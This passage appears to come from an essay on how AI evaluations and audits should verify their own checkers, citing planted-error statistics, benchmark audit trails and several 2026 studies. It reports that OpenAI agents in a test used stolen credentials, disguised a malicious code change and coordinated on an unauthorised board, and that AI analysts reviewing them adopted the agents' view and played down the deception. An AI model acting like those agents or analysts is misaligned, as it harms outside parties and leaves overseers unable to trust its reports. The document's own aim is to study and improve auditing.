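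Suppose the claim is that a checker misses fewer than 5% of planted errors, and the evidence is that it caught all of them. The table shows how often a worse checker would get the same perfect result:

| Planted errors | If it really misses 5% | If it really misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 60 | 5% | Less than 0.001% |

Catching ten out of ten planted defects is fair evidence against a miss rate of 20%, but weak evidence that the rate is below 5%. The single planted defect that Zhang and colleagues gave their auditor was an even weaker test. Mayo also points out that sincerely trying to find flaws isn't enough, because an evaluator can do so and still run a test that almost any checker would pass.

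Some statisticians reject this account. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, under which the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. The two sides would usually agree about control cases, since a checker that misses 2% of errors is far more likely to catch all 60 than one that misses 20%. They disagree about an evaluator who keeps adding control cases until the result looks good. Mayo holds that this weakens the evidence, but under the likelihood principle it makes no difference.

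A benchmark can also let the agents it tests prove that its tasks are defective. In *Vero* (2026), agents write software and prove that it meets its specifications, but they can also submit a computer-checked proof that the reference solution violates the specifications, that no program could satisfy one of them, or that several contradict each other. The benchmark's developers used this mechanism to improve the tasks. Without it, an impossible task would have counted as a failure by the agent. The mechanism won't catch a specification that is consistent but describes the wrong behavior.

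### Silent breakdowns become visible

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe failures in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They altered the benchmarks' questions and checked whether two models' scores changed only when they should. One alteration changed the style of the answer labels, but the program wrote the change to a field that the new scorer never read. On two benchmarks, every altered question reached that scorer unchanged. The alteration couldn't affect the scores, so the broken test would have looked like evidence that the benchmarks were stable.

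Repairing this fault introduced another. The repaired scorer looked for the possible answers only among the words to which the model gave the highest probabilities. When none of the answers was among them, the measured change was exactly zero. The team noticed the new fault only because they inspected the underlying probabilities after a rerun.

These faults support the argument, because they would not have been apparent from the final numbers. But a self-check can also miss a breakdown. The team used an older part of the program to measure the share of unchanged questions and found only 0.2% on one benchmark and 1.8% on the other, although the new scorer was receiving no changes. Control cases therefore need to pass through exactly the same software as ordinary verdicts.

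The team also required a result to meet six conditions before they would treat it as confirmed. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could have qualified, because the team had not yet implemented two of the conditions. This is a single case study, so it can't show how common such faults are.

### Published misses make selective reporting harder

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a norm for public rankings: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score should come with:

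- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the tasks don't mention
- what the maintainers did to limit leakage of the answers
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

Ganhotra's main example is OpenAI, which withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and for the suggested replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, five months later. Both times it published its findings but not its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks or see where OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro disagreed.

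OpenAI published findings against benchmarks it had recommended, but readers get less information about many internal benchmarks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how it was vetted. The norm would apply to internal benchmarks too.

An audit trail makes it harder to hide a bad result, but an evaluator can still leave out a whole audit that went badly. A dated plan helps readers spot such omissions by comparing the promised tests with the published ones. Zhang also labels every claim as confirmatory, meaning planned before the relevant data existed, or exploratory. A third label marks checks of the measuring tools, which Zhang promised to publish whatever the outcome. The labels matter because, as Zhang warns, the strongest-looking numbers in the study are not all equally strong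 evidence.

### Three checkers that failed a test fixed in advance

In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) needed automated checkers to judge which of two versions of a biology assistant's answer had more of a given feature, such as ordered steps or exact settings. To create pairs where the correct judgment was known, Mahato added or removed harmless placeholder sentences, or corrupted the answer to a question.

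Mahato fixed the pass marks before running the checkers. Among other requirements, a checker had to get the direction of the change right in at least 90% of these pairs overall and at least 80% of the pairs for each feature. Its verdict could change in at most 10% of cases when the two versions swapped places. Mahato would make no claims about the content of the assistant's answers unless at least two checkers from different model families qualified.

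| Checker | First audit, original analysis | First audit, corrected analysis | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.1% | 58.2% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 31.1% | 36.1% |
| o4-mini | 45.0% | 42.3% | 40.6% |

Mahato's original program mistakenly compared overall scores, when the plan called for comparing scores on the particular feature that had changed. Mahato found the mistake after seeing the results, kept the original output and published the correction separately. Because of this timing, Mahato states that the first audit "does not support a submitted primary claim". Mahato then froze the corrected program and applied it to a fresh set of 7,200 judgments, which also included some experimental question formats, and all three checkers failed again.

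In the first audit, accuracy was 96.3% when Mahato counted only the pairs that a majority vote settled, and 71.4% when the count included the 93 unsettled pairs. Mahato published both figures to show how selection can mislead, since the first alone could have made the checkers look excellent.

The pass marks were Mahato's own choice, but moderately lower ones would not have changed the result. In the first audit, no checker met a looser set of requirements that included 60% accuracy overall and 20% on each feature.

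The test itself may have caused some of the failures. When a checker got an added or removed sentence wrong, it had usually given both versions the same score, which could be reasonable if a placeholder sentence adds nothing. Changing the question format to ask about one feature at a time also raised accuracy on the same 240 pairs of new cases, from 13% to 79% for Gemini and from 46% to 93% for Claude.

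Mahato had decided in advance that a checker that failed could not be passed because of its results with the new format. A later test on further cases, with stricter rules about the form of the output, supported this decision, as the one-feature format averaged only 72% across the three models.

The study is good evidence that these checkers, with these instructions, were not ready to support claims about content. It doesn't show that the models are incapable of the task, and Mahato doesn't claim it does.

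### AI analysts that sided with the agents they reviewed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Three investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident had also run on that model.

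METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the analysts often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-looking description. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst suggested that even the first analyst's account might be too harsh, because the agent had "approval from the board". Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that this was an unauthorised message board where the agents were plotting with each other.

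The second review therefore made the account less accurate, although it was meant to check the first. Both analysts ran on the same model and read the same self-justifying transcript, so they were likely to share mistakes.

The investigators disclosed other errors. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data when drawing an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. A scan for agents that had considered alerting a human returned 10 cases, but only 3 to 6 were real. Greenblatt, the investigator who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the analysts' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and that the team checked the most important claims by hand.

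They tested some parts of the analysis more systematically:

| What they tested | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the transcripts were complete | Traced 100 random messages back to their authors | Found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for 6 more |
| Estimated times of agents' actions | Hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them | Half were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% within five minutes |
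| The same estimates | Compared 20 with OpenAI's records | Known times were right within seconds, and estimates within minutes |

The tracing test had already proved useful on an earlier set of about 285 transcripts. It traced only 3 of 15 messages about the attack to their authors, which suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6 of the 15. In a larger sample it found about a quarter, and it then supplied a much fuller set of transcripts. According to Greenblatt, the team's understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" as a result.

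The investigators also disclosed a weakness in their test of the time estimates. Known times tend to cluster, so hiding one usually left others close by, which made the test easier than estimating times in sparse stretches. The worst estimate was wrong by about nine hours.

The report gives no false-positive rate or miss rate for the scans that classified the agents' behaviour. Readers can rely on the finding that the transcripts were nearly complete, because the tracing test could easily have shown otherwise, and once did. They have much less reason to trust a finding that some kind of deception was rare, because the analysts tended to be charitable and nobody measured how much deception they missed.

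### Four objections

Self-auditing can look circular, because people might trust a checker for agreeing with the control cases and trust the control cases for agreeing with the checker. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarises a similar charge that the sociologist Harry Collins made against experimental physics. Collins argued that scientists consider an instrument good because it produces good results, and consider the results good because they come from a good instrument. He argued that only agreement from outside the experiment breaks this circle.

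Allan Franklin replied to Collins that calibration can validate an instrument independently of how anyone interprets its results. Physicists feed the instrument a substitute signal they already understand and check whether it responds correctly. Franklin considered Collins's example, the early search for gravitational waves, unusual, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*.

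A planted error can serve as the substitute signal. If deleting a line makes a program crash, anyone can confirm the error by running the program, without relying on the checker. The reasoning becomes circular again if the same model writes the errors, looks for them and scores the result. Collins's objection also still partly applies to kinds of cheating that nobody has identified yet, because an evaluator has no known example to plant.

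A second objection is that the people running the checker usually choose the controls, and can choose easy ones. For example, the owner of the τ²-bench grader could have reported its perfect record on agents that did nothing and left out the near-misses. Using a random sample of real verdicts leaves less room for this, as does having an outsider write some of the planted errors after the checker is frozen.

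Evaluators can also unintentionally tune a checker to its controls. A checker that misses 20% of errors has an 11% chance of catching all ten planted errors. If the evaluator tries ten equally poor prompts and their results are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. Similar prompts tend to succeed and fail together, so the real chance would be lower, but a perfect score would still be weak evidence that the checker is accurate. The evaluator should therefore test the frozen checker on new cases and publish the number of versions tried.

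Rubin (2025) argues that preregistering a plan doesn't make a test's severity easier to judge if researchers may depart from the plan after seeing the data. Nobody knows how many departures there would be over many imagined repetitions of the study, or how far they would raise the Type I error rate. Mahato's study partly addresses this problem. The first audit failed under both analyses, so the departure from the plan didn't change the decision, and the second audit applied the corrected analysis unchanged to new cases. But Rubin's objection still applies to a checker that passes only after a correction and isn't tested again.

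Finally, readers may mistake disclosure for accuracy. Publishing a checker's 40% miss rate doesn't lower it, and METR's frankness about its analysts didn't make their summaries more reliable. Disclosure adds credibility when it limits what the report claims, but not when the report lists its weaknesses and then states its conclusions just as firmly as before. Mahato, for example, made no claims about the content of answers, and Li, Fan and Zhuang present their six conditions mainly as a rule for withholding results.

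### Self-audit and independent audit

The operator of an evaluation has full access to the records and can audit every run, but it also decides what to test and what to publish. Independent auditors have less reason to hide a failure, though they usually depend on the operator for access.

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved in the incident. They disclosed that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent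 researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse training data.

Independent auditors also need to audit their own methods. METR's first tracing test found half as many messages as a more detailed search by OpenAI, the company under investigation. Internal and external audits work best together. The operator can measure error rates continuously, while an outsider writes some of the control cases and rechecks a random sample of verdicts, including ones the checker upheld.

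### The minimum a report should publish

A report that relies on a verification pass should include at least:

1. What each verdict means, which verdicts the pass checked and what happened to the flagged ones.
2. The versions of the checker, its prompt, the grader and the tasks.
3. The false-positive rate and the miss rate, with the counts and intervals behind them. Planted and natural errors need separate figures, and so does each model in a comparison.
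4. Where the control cases and reference labels came from, who chose them and whether anyone used them to adjust the checker.
5. The pass marks and the date they were fixed, the number of checker versions tried and every departure from the plan.
6. The number of missing, unreadable and undecided results, and how the analysis counted them.
7. The score before and after any correction, along with a score on the tasks that survived the audit.
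8. Any known leakage of answers, and any requirements that the tests enforce but the tasks don't mention.
9. The label for each task and the checker's decision on each verdict. If publishing these would expose the answers, an outside reviewer should have access to them.
10. Known breakdowns, the results they affected and any limits that another party placed on the audit or the report.
11. The claims that the audit does not support.

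Most of these items are records that a careful evaluator already keeps. The error rates take the most resources because they require new labels. An evaluator who lacks the resources for new labels can still publish the other items and state that the error rates are unknown.
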